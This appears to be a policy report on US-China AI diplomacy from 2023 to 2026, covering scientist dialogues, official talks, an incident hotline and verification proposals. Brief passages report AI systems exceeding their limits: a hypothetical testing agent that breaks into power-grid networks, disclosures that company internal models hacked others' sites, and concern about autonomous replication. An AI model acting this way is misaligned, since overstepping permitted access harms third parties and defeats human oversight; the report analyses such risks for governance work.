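The governments at Bletchley also commissioned a regular scientific review, which Bengio chairs. The second edition is dated 3 February 2026 (Singer and Munga, 2026, in *International AI Safety Report 2026*). More than 100 experts contributed to it, and 29 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) each nominated someone to an advisory panel. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026), in the same report, stress that the experts had full discretion over the content.

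That arrangement avoids a weakness of the UN's expert groups on cyber operations, where any member could block a report. Governments can't veto findings in the safety report, though they don't have to accept them. The experts summarise evidence and leave policy to others, which probably makes it easier for rival governments to nominate people.

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created its own scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, open to all 193 members. The Assembly appointed the panel's 40 experts in February 2026, with the United States voting against. The panel had its first report ready for the Global Dialogue's first meeting, in Geneva that July. The American speaker, a White House adviser rather than a minister, emphasised economic growth and AI adoption.

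Two weeks later, China launched a separate World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) counts 29 founding signatories, none of them a major Western democracy, and describes the organisation as a way to build AI infrastructure and skills in poorer countries. The United States was forming its own group. In November, it and nine other participants in Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on technology supply chains, promised closer coordination on sensitive technologies. *A Political Pact Cannot Put Brakes on Global AI Cooperation* (2026), published in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, objects to the agreement.

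### Three decisions in November 2026

On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to allow outside testing "where appropriate" and to warn one another about serious incidents. The Next Web reported that they set no deadlines or common limits on risk, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

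Twelve days later, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start drafting rules for autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision. They had discussed the subject for 13 years. According to The Science Diplomat, experts now have two years to write a text, but governments have not decided whether it will be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. Armed forces have adopted much more AI since the discussions began, so governments now have more to dismantle.

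On 23 November UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported. The Venice scientists had made a similar request two years earlier.

### What governments took from unofficial talks

The closest match in wording is in the statement ministers issued at the Seoul summit, ten weeks after the Beijing meeting. It listed among the severe risks AI systems that replicate and adapt "without explicit human approval or permission", almost the same phrase the scientists had used in Beijing. But people who test AI models had been discussing autonomous replication since 2023, and Bengio was by then advising the summit governments directly, so the ministers may have got the idea elsewhere. China did not sign the ministers' statement.

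Other claims of influence rest on weaker evidence. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, asserts that the Ditchley and Beijing statements informed later official negotiations. Colin Kahl, who led the American team in the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue, noted that the participants had agreed on human control of nuclear launch decisions before Presidents Biden and Xi endorsed the principle in November 2024. He did not show that either president took the principle from the dialogue, and keeping a human in the loop had been published American policy since 2022.

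The scientists' statements came too late to have prompted some official actions. The Venice scientists asked for a body to connect national safety authorities after ten countries and the EU had already agreed at Seoul to link their safety institutes. The Shanghai meeting ended the day before the conference at which China released a global plan for AI governance, which Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) covers. Officials must have drafted most of the plan before they could read the scientists' statement.

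The best evidence concerns the China AI Safety and Development Association, which Chinese research bodies launched alongside the Paris summit in February 2025. They presented it as China's counterpart to the British and American safety institutes. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, traced its origins through dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese documents. They found that a small group of Chinese scientists had worried about advanced AI since the late 2010s. The group's concerns were taken more seriously in China when prominent Chinese experts attended Bletchley and signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk. Some of those experts then built an association that could take part in international discussions while suiting China's domestic politics.

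Its leading figures include Yao, the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying, and Xue Lan, who advises China's cabinet. All three signed the Beijing, Venice and Shanghai statements. This is close to what Haas meant by an epistemic community.

But the association mainly represents China abroad and does not test Chinese models itself. Singer and colleagues think the government backs it largely to gain a part in global governance. They see signs in a speech by Xi that the association may be influencing China's leaders, but do not claim proof. Asia Society found in 2026 that Chinese regulators still concentrated on politically sensitive content, and judged that they were unlikely to take up proposals about losing control of AI.

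The safety report has also reached Chinese policy circles. In May 2026 the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, one of the country's oldest foreign policy think tanks, cited it in an essay arguing that China and the United States must manage AI risks together, according to Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. Although the essay is not government policy, the citation shows that people on both sides can use the same description of the evidence.

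People who have negotiated for governments expect less from official talks on AI than people who attend unofficial ones. Kimmel asked seven former American officials and six participants in unofficial dialogues to rate the chance of progress on twelve topics for official talks. The former officials gave only two topics a better than even chance: nuclear risk, and using new models to repair flaws in open-source software. The other group was more hopeful about nearly every topic. Kimmel found most of the respondents through his own contacts, so the exact ratings are weak evidence, but the difference between the groups is believable.

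### The five questions

Researchers were in contact before AI came to be seen firmly as a security issue, but most of the organised dialogue began afterwards. The Brookings-Tsinghua talks began in between, when people in Washington and Beijing already spoke of an arms race, but three years before the broad US chip controls and before either government had settled its policy on military AI.

Participants gave their time and took some risk with their reputations. The scientists asked much more of governments, and none of the four main summit texts includes their most expensive request, that a third of research spending go to safety.

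Verification has been weak even where the promises were public. At Seoul, 16 companies, including Zhipu AI, promised to publish how they would handle severe risks, and anyone could check whether they had published. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reported in October 2025 that compliance was patchy worldwide and that no Chinese signatory had kept the promise.

Scholars led the unofficial talks, and the companies building the most advanced models had few representatives there. One Anthropic researcher signed the Venice and Shanghai statements, but nobody from OpenAI or Google appears on the published lists for the four IDAIS meetings. Edelman points out that UN bodies described as "intergovernmental" usually exclude companies too.

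The unofficial channels have lasted. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams kept meeting through the pandemic, the chip controls and two changes of American president, although Xiao said new sanctions made the meetings harder to hold. Official talks on AI, by contrast, stopped for two years after a single meeting.

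## 2023 to 2026: Official talks on AI between the United States and China

At a summit in Woodside, California, on 15 November 2023, President Biden and President Xi agreed that their governments should hold official talks on AI. They also restored military contacts that China had suspended in August 2022, after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan. By then, the broad US controls on chip exports to China had been in place for a year.

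The two governments described the planned talks differently. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023), they were meant to address the risks of advanced AI and improve its safety. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden* (2023) lists them next to a working group on illegal drugs and gives no purpose. Much more of the text covers Xi's complaint that American export controls were a way to contain China.

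In *Three Takeaways From the Biden-Xi Meeting* (Huang, Kardon and Sheehan, 2023), Matt Sheehan, a specialist on Chinese AI policy, pointed out that it was unclear who in Beijing was in charge of AI. The Cyberspace Administration, which regulates the internet, had written most of China's AI rules, but the science ministry had led the delegation to the Bletchley summit two weeks earlier. Sheehan advised the Americans to start by learning how each country regulated AI, since domestic rules would shape the technology more than any treaty. He thought talks could have the most influence while officials were still making up their minds. This is the argument for early talks, but he applied it to safety rules, which were still new, and not to the security rivalry.

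### Geneva, 14 May 2024

The delegations met once, in Geneva. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024) and the Chinese account, which the technology policy newsletter Geopolitechs translated, agree on who attended.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Led by | Tarun Chhabra, who handled technology and national security at the White House, and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for emerging technology | Yang Tao, head of the Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania |
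| Also represented | The Commerce Department | The ministries for science and industry, the economic planning commission, the Cyberspace Administration and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office |
| Raised | How each country manages AI risk, and misuse of AI, including by China | A leading role for the United Nations, and American restrictions on Chinese AI |
| Afterwards | Wanted to keep lines of communication open | Promised to carry out what the presidents had agreed |

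The two governments announced no agreement and no date for a second meeting. Brookings thinks the discussion drifted into politics and trade because the delegations were mismatched, with technical experts from the United States and political officials from China. The delegation lists suggest a smaller contrast. Chhabra and Center worked mainly on technology policy, as Project Syndicate notes, and the Chinese delegation included the people who write China's AI rules. Brookings also describes the meeting as focused on military AI, though neither government mentioned that subject.

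The choice of Yang as leader is better evidence of a mismatch. China's Foreign Ministry has an arms control department that handles international negotiations on AI, but it put the North America department in charge. Geopolitechs concluded that China saw the meeting mostly as part of its relations with the United States, with AI safety second. China's AI dialogue with Britain in May 2025 supports this conclusion. The same four ministries and agencies took part as in Geneva, but the head of arms control led the Chinese side, according to the Foreign Ministry.

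Chip controls were the other difficulty. The Chinese delegates protested about them, and *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024), from the Singaporean research institute RSIS, predicted that they would trouble any later round too. The Biden administration was reportedly considering extending them to AI models. Geopolitechs found a similar division among experts outside government. Americans wanted to know whether China was serious about catastrophic dangers such as AI that helps people make biological weapons. Chinese experts were more concerned about China's right to develop AI. Some also thought that China was already ahead on safety, because its companies had to obey binding rules while American companies had made voluntary promises.

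These disagreements don't fully explain why there was no second meeting. At Woodside, Xi complained about the controls but still agreed to talk. RSIS warned that a new Trump administration might suspend the dialogue, but Biden's officials held no second round in the eight months they had left after Geneva. With an American election coming, Chinese officials may have seen little point in pursuing talks that the next president could cancel.

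### One sentence on nuclear weapons

When Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024, they affirmed the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Dawn reported that China's official summary made the same point. In the White House's *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters that the two countries had never made this statement before.

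The United States had adopted this policy on its own in 2022, and shortly before the Geneva meeting an American official had publicly urged China to do the same. China's arsenal was growing quickly. RSIS cites estimates of 350 warheads in 2021 and about 500 in January 2024, compared with 3,708 in the American arsenal.

The statement covers very little. Suppose an AI system watching for missiles falsely reports an attack, a second system recommends launching at once, and a president with ten minutes to decide accepts the advice. This would not break the promise, because a human made the decision, even though everything the president knew came from the machines. On military AI in general, Biden and Xi said only that countries should develop it prudently and responsibly.

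Neither government can check what the other has built into its command system. That mattered little here, because each wanted to keep humans in control whatever the other did. In the earlier formula, being cheated (*L*) was about as good as having no statement (*S*), so the statement required almost no trust. Brookings similarly argues that the two sides had negotiated only when and how to announce the policy.

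Concordia AI credits the Geneva talks with producing the statement. The talks may have helped, but American officials had asked for the statement before Geneva, and the presidents could have agreed on it without any dialogue.

### Two years without talks

The two governments held no further formal discussion of AI risks until 2026. Trump returned to office in January 2025 and escalated a trade war with China that year. China was willing to talk to Britain in the same period, so the problem was specific to its relations with the United States. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called for the official US-China dialogue to resume.

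On 7 April Anthropic announced that it would not release Claude Mythos publicly. It gave access to selected organisations, eventually about 150 in 15 countries, so they could fix the flaws the model found. None of these organisations were Chinese, and Anthropic refused a request from a Chinese think tank. Brookings considers the announcement the turning point for restarting official talks.

### Beijing, May 2026

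Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May, when relations were tense. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) reports that shortly before the visit, Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Chinese organisations of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal advanced American AI, and that the State Department imposed sanctions on three Chinese companies for supplying satellite images that helped Iran strike American forces.

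The presidents nevertheless agreed that their governments would talk about AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the aim was to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors" such as criminals and terrorists. China's Foreign Ministry confirmed the agreement on 19 May in much vaguer terms. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes the ministry's spokesman on the need to promote AI's development and improve its governance.

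Bessent thought talks could begin within four to eight weeks, but in mid-July Brookings was still reporting rumours about whom China would send. By then the United States had extended its controls to AI models, as observers of the Geneva talks had feared. On 12 June the government ordered Anthropic to restrict foreign access to Mythos and to Claude Fable 5, a version with added safeguards. It later lifted the order for Fable 5 but continued to limit the more capable Mythos 5 to approved American users.

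### Washington, September 2026

The first reported exchange took place in New York on 20 September, as part of trade negotiations. Vice-premier He Lifeng led the Chinese side and Bessent led the American side. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) covers AI in one sentence at the end. Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel* adds that the officials discussed sharing information about risks and giving early warning of threats.

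Xi began a state visit to Washington three days later. Late on 25 September the White House announced that the two countries had set up a dialogue and would open a channel for incidents, and Beijing confirmed this the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts, which are nearly identical.

| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
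| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The White House said that both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The Chinese government kept calling it AI. This is a smaller problem than the one American and Russian diplomats had with "information security", because the two governments mean the same thing by different words. It could still cause trouble, because most researchers use "superintelligence" to mean AI far beyond human ability. An official who read the American text that way might think that an accident with an ordinary model did not need to be reported.

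The two governments were further apart on what the talks were for. *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) contrasts Xi, who said AI must develop under human control, with Trump, who had repeatedly dismissed fears that it could threaten humanity. Trump also said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that Kratsios wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". China had asked in Geneva for the United Nations to lead on global governance, so the governments were no closer on the question after two years.

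ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two countries also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces, though China's one-page statement gave few details.

### Shenzhen, November 2026

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in control of them. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes him as also wanting to prevent "a misunderstanding between our two systems". Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November.

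After the meeting, Trump said he and Xi had agreed that some guardrails were needed, a change from his position in September, but he did not describe them. The two had discussed superintelligence without going into what the word meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

Bessent was more specific on television the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him describing the agreement in two ways: humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and AI should not act alone in "major military actions". A drone that picks out and attacks a single lorry would break the first rule but probably not the second. Bessent's remarks are the only evidence of the agreement, so it is unclear which version Xi accepted, or whether he accepted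 either. The 2024 nuclear statement was stronger in this respect because both governments had published it.

Three days before the summit, on 16 November, the US Commerce Department had tightened its restrictions on advanced chips. The new rules covered data centres outside China where Chinese customers can rent computing power. Bessent said that Nvidia's H200 was still the best chip China could buy with a licence, and that Chinese companies had ordered few of them. Nvidia also faced a spying allegation that month, which China called groundless. The company said its board had no reason to think that national security or its secrets had been compromised. According to Bessent, the allegation did not come up in the leaders' meeting, although a spying scandal in 1999 had ended contact between American and Chinese nuclear laboratories.

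It is unclear whether officials have met under the new dialogue. The November exchange that the two governments referred to may have been the presidents' own conversation, and reports of the Shenzhen summit do not name any delegations for AI. As of 5 December, a fourth meeting between Trump and Xi was planned for mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. The United States has asked the G20 not to govern AI. In July, *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'* (Patrick, 2026) cited sources who said that American officials had cut the summit's agenda and saw it chiefly as a setting for the two leaders. Any result on AI will therefore probably come from Trump and Xi rather than the G20.

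### What is known about the incident channel

| | Known | Unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Status | The two governments agreed in September to set it up, and were still developing it on 12 November | Whether anyone can use it yet |
| Subject | Serious incidents involving either country's advanced models, in the American description | Whether it covers military systems, or criminals using a Chinese or American model in a third country |
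| Threshold for an alert | Before the summit the United States proposed incidents that threaten national security | Whether China agreed, and who decides in each capital |
| Staffing | No public details | Which agencies run it, at what hours and in which language |
| Duties after an alert | No public details | Whether the other side must reply, how soon, and what evidence the sender must share |

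The description of 12 November comes from EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). Criminal misuse may be the hardest case to assign. Most Chinese models are open, so anyone can download and change them without the developer knowing. The company and the Chinese government might then have nothing to report.

A hypothetical incident can show which of these gaps would matter first. An American company's AI agent, hired to test a customer's defences, exceeds its instructions and starts breaking into the networks of power companies in eastern China. The company takes three hours to notice and another six to work out what happened and tell Washington. American officials spend eight hours arguing over whether this counts as a threat to national security, and sending the warning takes one more. China gets the warning 18 hours after the break-ins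 began, which is too late if its leaders decide how to respond after 12.

Most of the delay comes before there is a message to send, so having staff on duty day and night would not fix this, but a threshold agreed in advance might. If any unauthorised entry into the other country's power grid had to be reported, officials might need one hour instead of eight, and the warning would arrive after 11 hours. Staffing would then matter, because a desk in Beijing left unattended for two hours would delay the warning to 13 hours, after Chinese leaders had decided how to respond. The company also has to tell its own government promptly, which a line between two capitals cannot ensure.

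Chinese officials would then have to decide whether to believe the message. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, warns that countries could easily mistake AI-enabled cyber incidents for deliberate escalation. Suppose that before any message Chinese officials think there is a 60 per cent chance that the attack is deliberate. They expect the United States to send a warning after 90 per cent of real accidents, but also after 30 per cent of deliberate attacks, as cover. A warning then lowers their estimate from 60 per cent to about 33 per cent:

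(0.6 × 0.3) / (0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.9) ≈ 0.33

If each side had to hand over records that the other could check, false warnings would be harder to send. If false warnings followed only 5 per cent of deliberate attacks, the estimate would fall to about 8 per cent. The United States might object that such records reveal how the model works. American and Soviet scientists solved a similar problem in 1988 by filtering the signals they recorded from each other's nuclear tests.

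The channel could also make matters worse. Before it exists, Chinese officials learn nothing from Washington's silence, and their estimate of the chance that an incident was an attack stays at 60 per cent. Once they expect a warning after most accidents, silence becomes evidence of an attack, and with the original figures the estimate rises to about 91 per cent. A government that was only slow, or that thought the incident too minor to report, would look like an attacker. This is another reason to settle the threshold for reporting before announcing that the line is open.

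Even a well-designed hotline works only if someone answers it. In 2023, Isaac Kardon, writing with Huang and colleagues, called it "a heroic assumption" that the Chinese army would pick up the phone in a crisis.

### Why the talks restarted

Growing danger is the explanation that best fits Bessent's words. He wanted to keep powerful models from criminals, and the Beijing agreement came five weeks after the Mythos announcement. Some people in China drew the same conclusion. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations used Mythos as an example in its May essay. But the espionage campaign that used Claude had already made the danger visible in 2025, and no official talks followed.

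Relations between the two governments had also improved in 2026, after the trade war of the previous year. They had a truce on tariffs, and their leaders planned to meet four times in eight months. This improvement seems to have mattered for AI, since Bessent and He were trade negotiators and the official record lists AI alongside tariffs, coal and farm goods. Better relations explain why the governments had meetings where they could raise AI, but not why either wanted to discuss it.

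Asia Times reported a third explanation from Chinese state media and commentators, that Washington asked for talks because it feared losing the AI race, especially after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in Shanghai on 17 July. Those partnerships cannot have led to the Beijing agreement, which came two months earlier. A more general fear of Chinese progress might have played a part, which would fit the view that rivals bargain seriously only as they approach parity. But Bessent said publicly that China was probably many years behind in chips, although he would have had reason to say so whatever he believed.

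Some Americans wanted talks because they distrusted China. Former officials told Chow, for *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026), that discussing safety would give Washington insight into China's advances and weaknesses. Chinese officials can presumably learn about the United States the same way. This motive makes talks easier to defend at home, but it also gives each side a reason to try to learn more than it reveals.

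The most likely explanation combines the first two. Mythos posed a danger to both governments, and the truce gave them an occasion to discuss it. If that is right, security concerns both helped and hindered the talks. Officials came together because they feared what criminals might do with AI, but in the same week, three days before a summit, the American government imposed new chip controls because it feared China's progress.

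### The five questions

Every official meeting on AI came after the chip controls of October 2022. Talks were therefore still possible once AI was firmly framed as a security issue, but they may have been less useful than earlier talks would have been. The chip dispute took up part of the only session whose agenda is known in any detail.

Neither government has given up anything it valued. The nuclear statement described what both already intended to do, and the incident channel commits them only to having a way to send messages. The Chinese government wanted a concession on chips, but the United States tightened its controls on them.

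None of these promises comes with a way to check it. An outsider cannot see whether a human really controls a nuclear launch or a drone strike. Compliance with the military agreement reported from Shenzhen could be checked only against Bessent's description of it.

Officials ran all of the talks. In 2024 they came from technology and foreign policy offices, and in 2026 mainly from the trade negotiations. Neither government has announced a role for scientists or the companies that build the models, although the companies would be the first to know about most accidents.

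The Geneva dialogue lapsed during an election and a trade war. The 2026 talks have so far continued despite new chip controls and a spying allegation, but they have not yet faced a serious break in relations. Because the same officials handle AI and trade, a collapse of the tariff truce could also end the AI talks. The truce was due to expire in January 2027, and its future was still unsettled after Shenzhen.

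## 2025 and 2026: The dispute over what AI talks should cover and what they risk

When the American and Chinese governments agreed in 2026 to talk about AI, they left the purpose of the talks vague, and analysts in Washington offered their own proposals. Few opposed talks, and even some who wanted tighter chip controls supported them. They disagreed about whether the two governments should promise each other anything and how much American experts could safely explain to Chinese ones.

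In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) classifies the dialogue and the incident channel as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and lower the risk of accidental escalation. These measures do not restrain either country's AI or change the balance between them.

### From talking to slowing down

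The most cautious proposal, the R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China*, came out a week before the Beijing summit in May. The free-market think tank recommends talking but signing nothing, and cites two treaties as warnings. In 1922 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy limited the tonnage of their battleships. Japan withdrew in 1934 and began building freely, after the others had spent years planning their navies around the limits. The Soviet Union stayed in the Biological Weapons Convention but secretly violated it. The institute thinks an AI treaty would risk both withdrawal and secret cheating, because nobody can measure a model's power as simply as a ship's tonnage. It also objects that the Treasury, which led the American side, "has no business establishing technical norms around AI safety".

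These examples are weaker than they look. Japan had to give two years' notice, so its rivals had warning, and the United States had already given up its germ weapons before it signed the Convention. But the institute is right that hidden cheating would be a serious problem for any promise about AI.

Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander, writing for Brookings, want technical specialists from the US and Chinese governments to meet regularly and share methods of testing models and reducing risks. The talks would start with models that help people carry out cyber attacks or make weapons of mass destruction, and with errors that could damage critical infrastructure. They would not involve trading concessions, and would exclude chip controls, Chinese access to American models, and any pressure on China to stop releasing open models.

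They consider two other proposals too ambitious for now. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants agreements that would place some limits on China's AI development and modest limits on America's. Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, suggests that the governments define red lines on matters like cyber operations and model theft.

Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, calls the modest approach "AI safety in parallel". Each government would reduce risks for its own reasons, whatever the other did, and use the talks to get better at it. American officials could not simply trust a Chinese promise to test for some danger, but they could usually tell from a detailed conversation whether their counterparts had thought seriously about it. Sheehan also thinks Americans could learn from China's system of compulsory registration and testing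 without copying its censorship.

In *Before the first AI crisis*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking. Kimmel's example of what can happen without one is the 2023 dispute over a Chinese spy balloon, when the US defence secretary tried to call his counterpart on a crisis line and the Chinese army did not connect the call. Regular meetings can't force anyone to answer, but annual meetings helped the American and Soviet navies keep their channel working when relations were bad.

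The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) goes furthest. The think tank published it shortly before Xi's September visit. In July OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that some of their internal models had hacked other organisations' sites. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had also signed a letter asking the US government to support international efforts to "pace" automated AI development, meaning to control its speed. The think tank wants the two governments to begin discussing this, and proposes five results to aim for:

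- an "AI red phone" for urgent safety concerns
- a shared definition of a security threat serious enough to justify slowing down
- a working group with a date for its next meeting
- a declaration that both countries should publish research on keeping AI under control
- a joint statement by the two presidents

Later that month the governments announced an incident channel and a further exchange of views, but nothing about pacing. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had already dismissed a pause because "the Chinese won't pause". The think tank responds that American officials should ask the Chinese whether they would.

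A government would lose little by asking, but slowing down would require much more trust. In the earlier formula, suppose that slowing together is worth 100 to a government (*D*), racing is worth 40 (*S*) and slowing alone is worth nothing (*L*). The government would need to be more than 40 per cent confident that its rival will slow too before slowing down itself. If it could detect cheating within weeks and speed up again, slowing alone might be worth 35, and the threshold would fall to about 8 per cent. The nuclear testing moratorium of 1958 to 1961 had no such safeguard, and the Soviet Union used the pause to prepare its next tests.

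The former officials in Kimmel's poll, who were experienced negotiators, doubted that talks would achieve much. But they broadly agreed with participants in unofficial dialogues that cooperation on the listed subjects would be valuable. Four subjects scored best on value and feasibility combined: AI that helps people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, biosecurity controls on models, use of AI by criminals and terrorists, and nuclear risk. Kimmel would start with a working group on one or two of these.

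### What Chinese commentators suspect

Some Chinese commentators see talk of safety as another way to hold China back. *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, warned before the September talks that they could become an attempt to contain China's technology. The Center for American Progress quotes a CCTV post saying that the talks must distinguish "a genuine security threat" from ordinary technological competition, and that the United States must first prove that any rules bind its own companies.

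The think tank considers the second condition mostly met already. The US government had restricted releases by Anthropic and OpenAI but not Chinese open models, and Illinois will require independent audits of the most advanced models from 2028. But in the same report, the think tank criticizes the federal system for approving models as secret, so Chinese officials would have trouble confirming that it works as described.

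Their suspicion has some basis. American officials said in 2022 that they wanted the largest possible lead over China, and McGuire openly hopes that safety agreements will constrain Chinese development. Kimmel thinks China may see ambitious proposals as a covert way to contain its rise. He compares its position to its approach to nuclear weapons, where it appears to be building towards parity instead of negotiating from a weaker position.

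China's government has its own reasons to worry about AI. In a 2021 position paper quoted by Lonergan, it warned that military AI could deepen "strategic miscalculation". An AI system that caused nationwide chaos could also threaten the Communist Party's hold on power. The Center for American Progress thinks Chinese leaders probably fear a rushed American model more than one of their own. The American and Chinese governments may still mean different things by safety. Kimmel notes that when Xi calls for "secure and controllable" AI, he may mean protection from foreign threats as well as protection for users.

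### Which safety research could rivals share?

Even a modest exchange of technical practice requires someone to decide which practices are safe to share. Singer, Ben Bucknall and their co-authors compared four areas of research for this purpose. Verification confirms claims about an AI system or the computers it uses. Protocols are written procedures, such as a company's safety framework or a standard for reporting incidents. Infrastructure means shared computers and software, and evaluation means testing what models can do. For each area, they considered four risks:

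| Area | Advancing dangerous AI everywhere | Helping a rival catch up or pull ahead | Exposing secrets | Giving a rival a chance to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Unlikely for most methods | Low if a check confirms only what both sides already know | Inspectors might learn about hardware and security | A hidden flaw could let a cheat pass |
| Protocols | Very low, since they write down existing knowledge | Very low where knowledge is shared | Avoidable if they leave out sensitive subjects | No direct access to systems, but a state could bend standards in its favour |
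| Infrastructure | Possible, since safety tools often have other uses | A large hidden advantage is unlikely on a shared system | Possible if it builds on national systems | Misuse of computing power, or hidden access |
| Evaluation | Mostly indirect, if developers aim for high scores | Methods for drawing out a model's full abilities could improve it | High for cyber attacks, low for false or biased answers | Low for shared test questions, higher for joint testing of models |

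They judge verification and protocols the easier areas for cooperation, but do not rule out the other two. Their ranking reflects only how safe cooperation would be, because they do not compare the benefits of each area.

The tests people most want to discuss are also the most likely to expose secrets. MacCarthy and Schonander want specialists to compare tests for cyber attacks and weapons, and the experts in Kimmel's poll also rated weapons highly as a topic. Sheehan considers such exchanges "delicate but doable", and would discuss only general approaches to testing if the details seemed too risky.

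Protocols may be the most useful place to start, because the incident channel needs them. The two governments have not published a common definition of an AI incident, and Singer and his co-authors suggest working on one, including rules for who must be told what. RAND adds that American officials could learn from China's experience, since all three of its regulations on AI systems as of early 2025 required some kind of incident reporting.

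### Verification, worked through

Suppose the American and Chinese governments both promise to report any training run that uses more than 10²⁶ calculations. An American company trains a model for 90 days on 20,000 chips, each able to perform 10¹⁵ calculations a second, and says it stayed under the limit. Chinese and American researchers are considering whether to work together on a way to check such claims.

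The research would probably not make AI more dangerous everywhere, since no one learns to build a better model by counting calculations. Some other kinds of verification carry more risk. Formal methods, which prove mathematically that a system has certain properties, could reveal properties its developers had not known about.

The check should not help China catch up either, if it confirms only a claim the company already made. Singer and his co-authors compare this to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let foreign aircraft photograph their territory, but only with certified sensors of an agreed resolution.

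Secrets are harder to protect. An inspector who knows only the number of chips, their speed and the number of days can work out that the run used at most about 1.6 × 10²⁶ calculations, which is over the limit. The chips did useful work only 40 per cent of the time, so the true figure was about 6 × 10²⁵. But to prove that the run stayed under the limit, the company would have to reveal how efficiently it uses its chips, which competitors would like to know. An inspector walking around the data centre might also learn about its security. A sealed device that reported only whether the run had stayed under the limit would avoid both problems, if engineers could make it tamper-proof.

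A researcher could also build a secret flaw into the device that would let their own country later break the promise undetected. Singer and his co-authors suggest publishing the design and paying outsiders to find flaws in it.

By these criteria, the project looks suitable for rivals to do together, although the methods are still immature. Neither government would have to install the device afterwards. Similarly, in 1988 American and Soviet scientists jointly tried out methods of measuring nuclear tests before the treaty that needed those methods came into force.

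### How far the nuclear comparison holds

Much of this debate draws on nuclear history. Hatz reviewed 43 works that apply lessons from that history to AI and found that many do not depend on the two technologies being alike. A nuclear policy that would fail for AI can still be a useful warning, and radical proposals such as the Baruch Plan can make bold ideas about AI easier to discuss. Four differences between AI and nuclear technology matter most when diplomats want to reuse an old agreement.

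Private companies lead the development of AI, so a government can promise a rival only what it can make its companies do. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) reports on a meeting of more than 60 specialists. They found that officials often understood too little about AI models to write precise rules, and that developers knew too little about nuclear operations to predict how their systems would behave in them.

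The danger is also harder to define. Hiroshima showed what a nuclear weapon could do, but experts still disagree about the risks from AI, and governments have no agreed measure of when a model becomes too dangerous. Even a numerical limit would not settle everything, because nuclear test-ban negotiators agreed on a seismic limit in 1960 without knowing how large an explosion it allowed.

Verification is harder as well. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes two Soviet missiles that looked identical from the outside, only one of which was banned. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons their warheads gave off. No comparable instrument can yet show what a piece of software will do.

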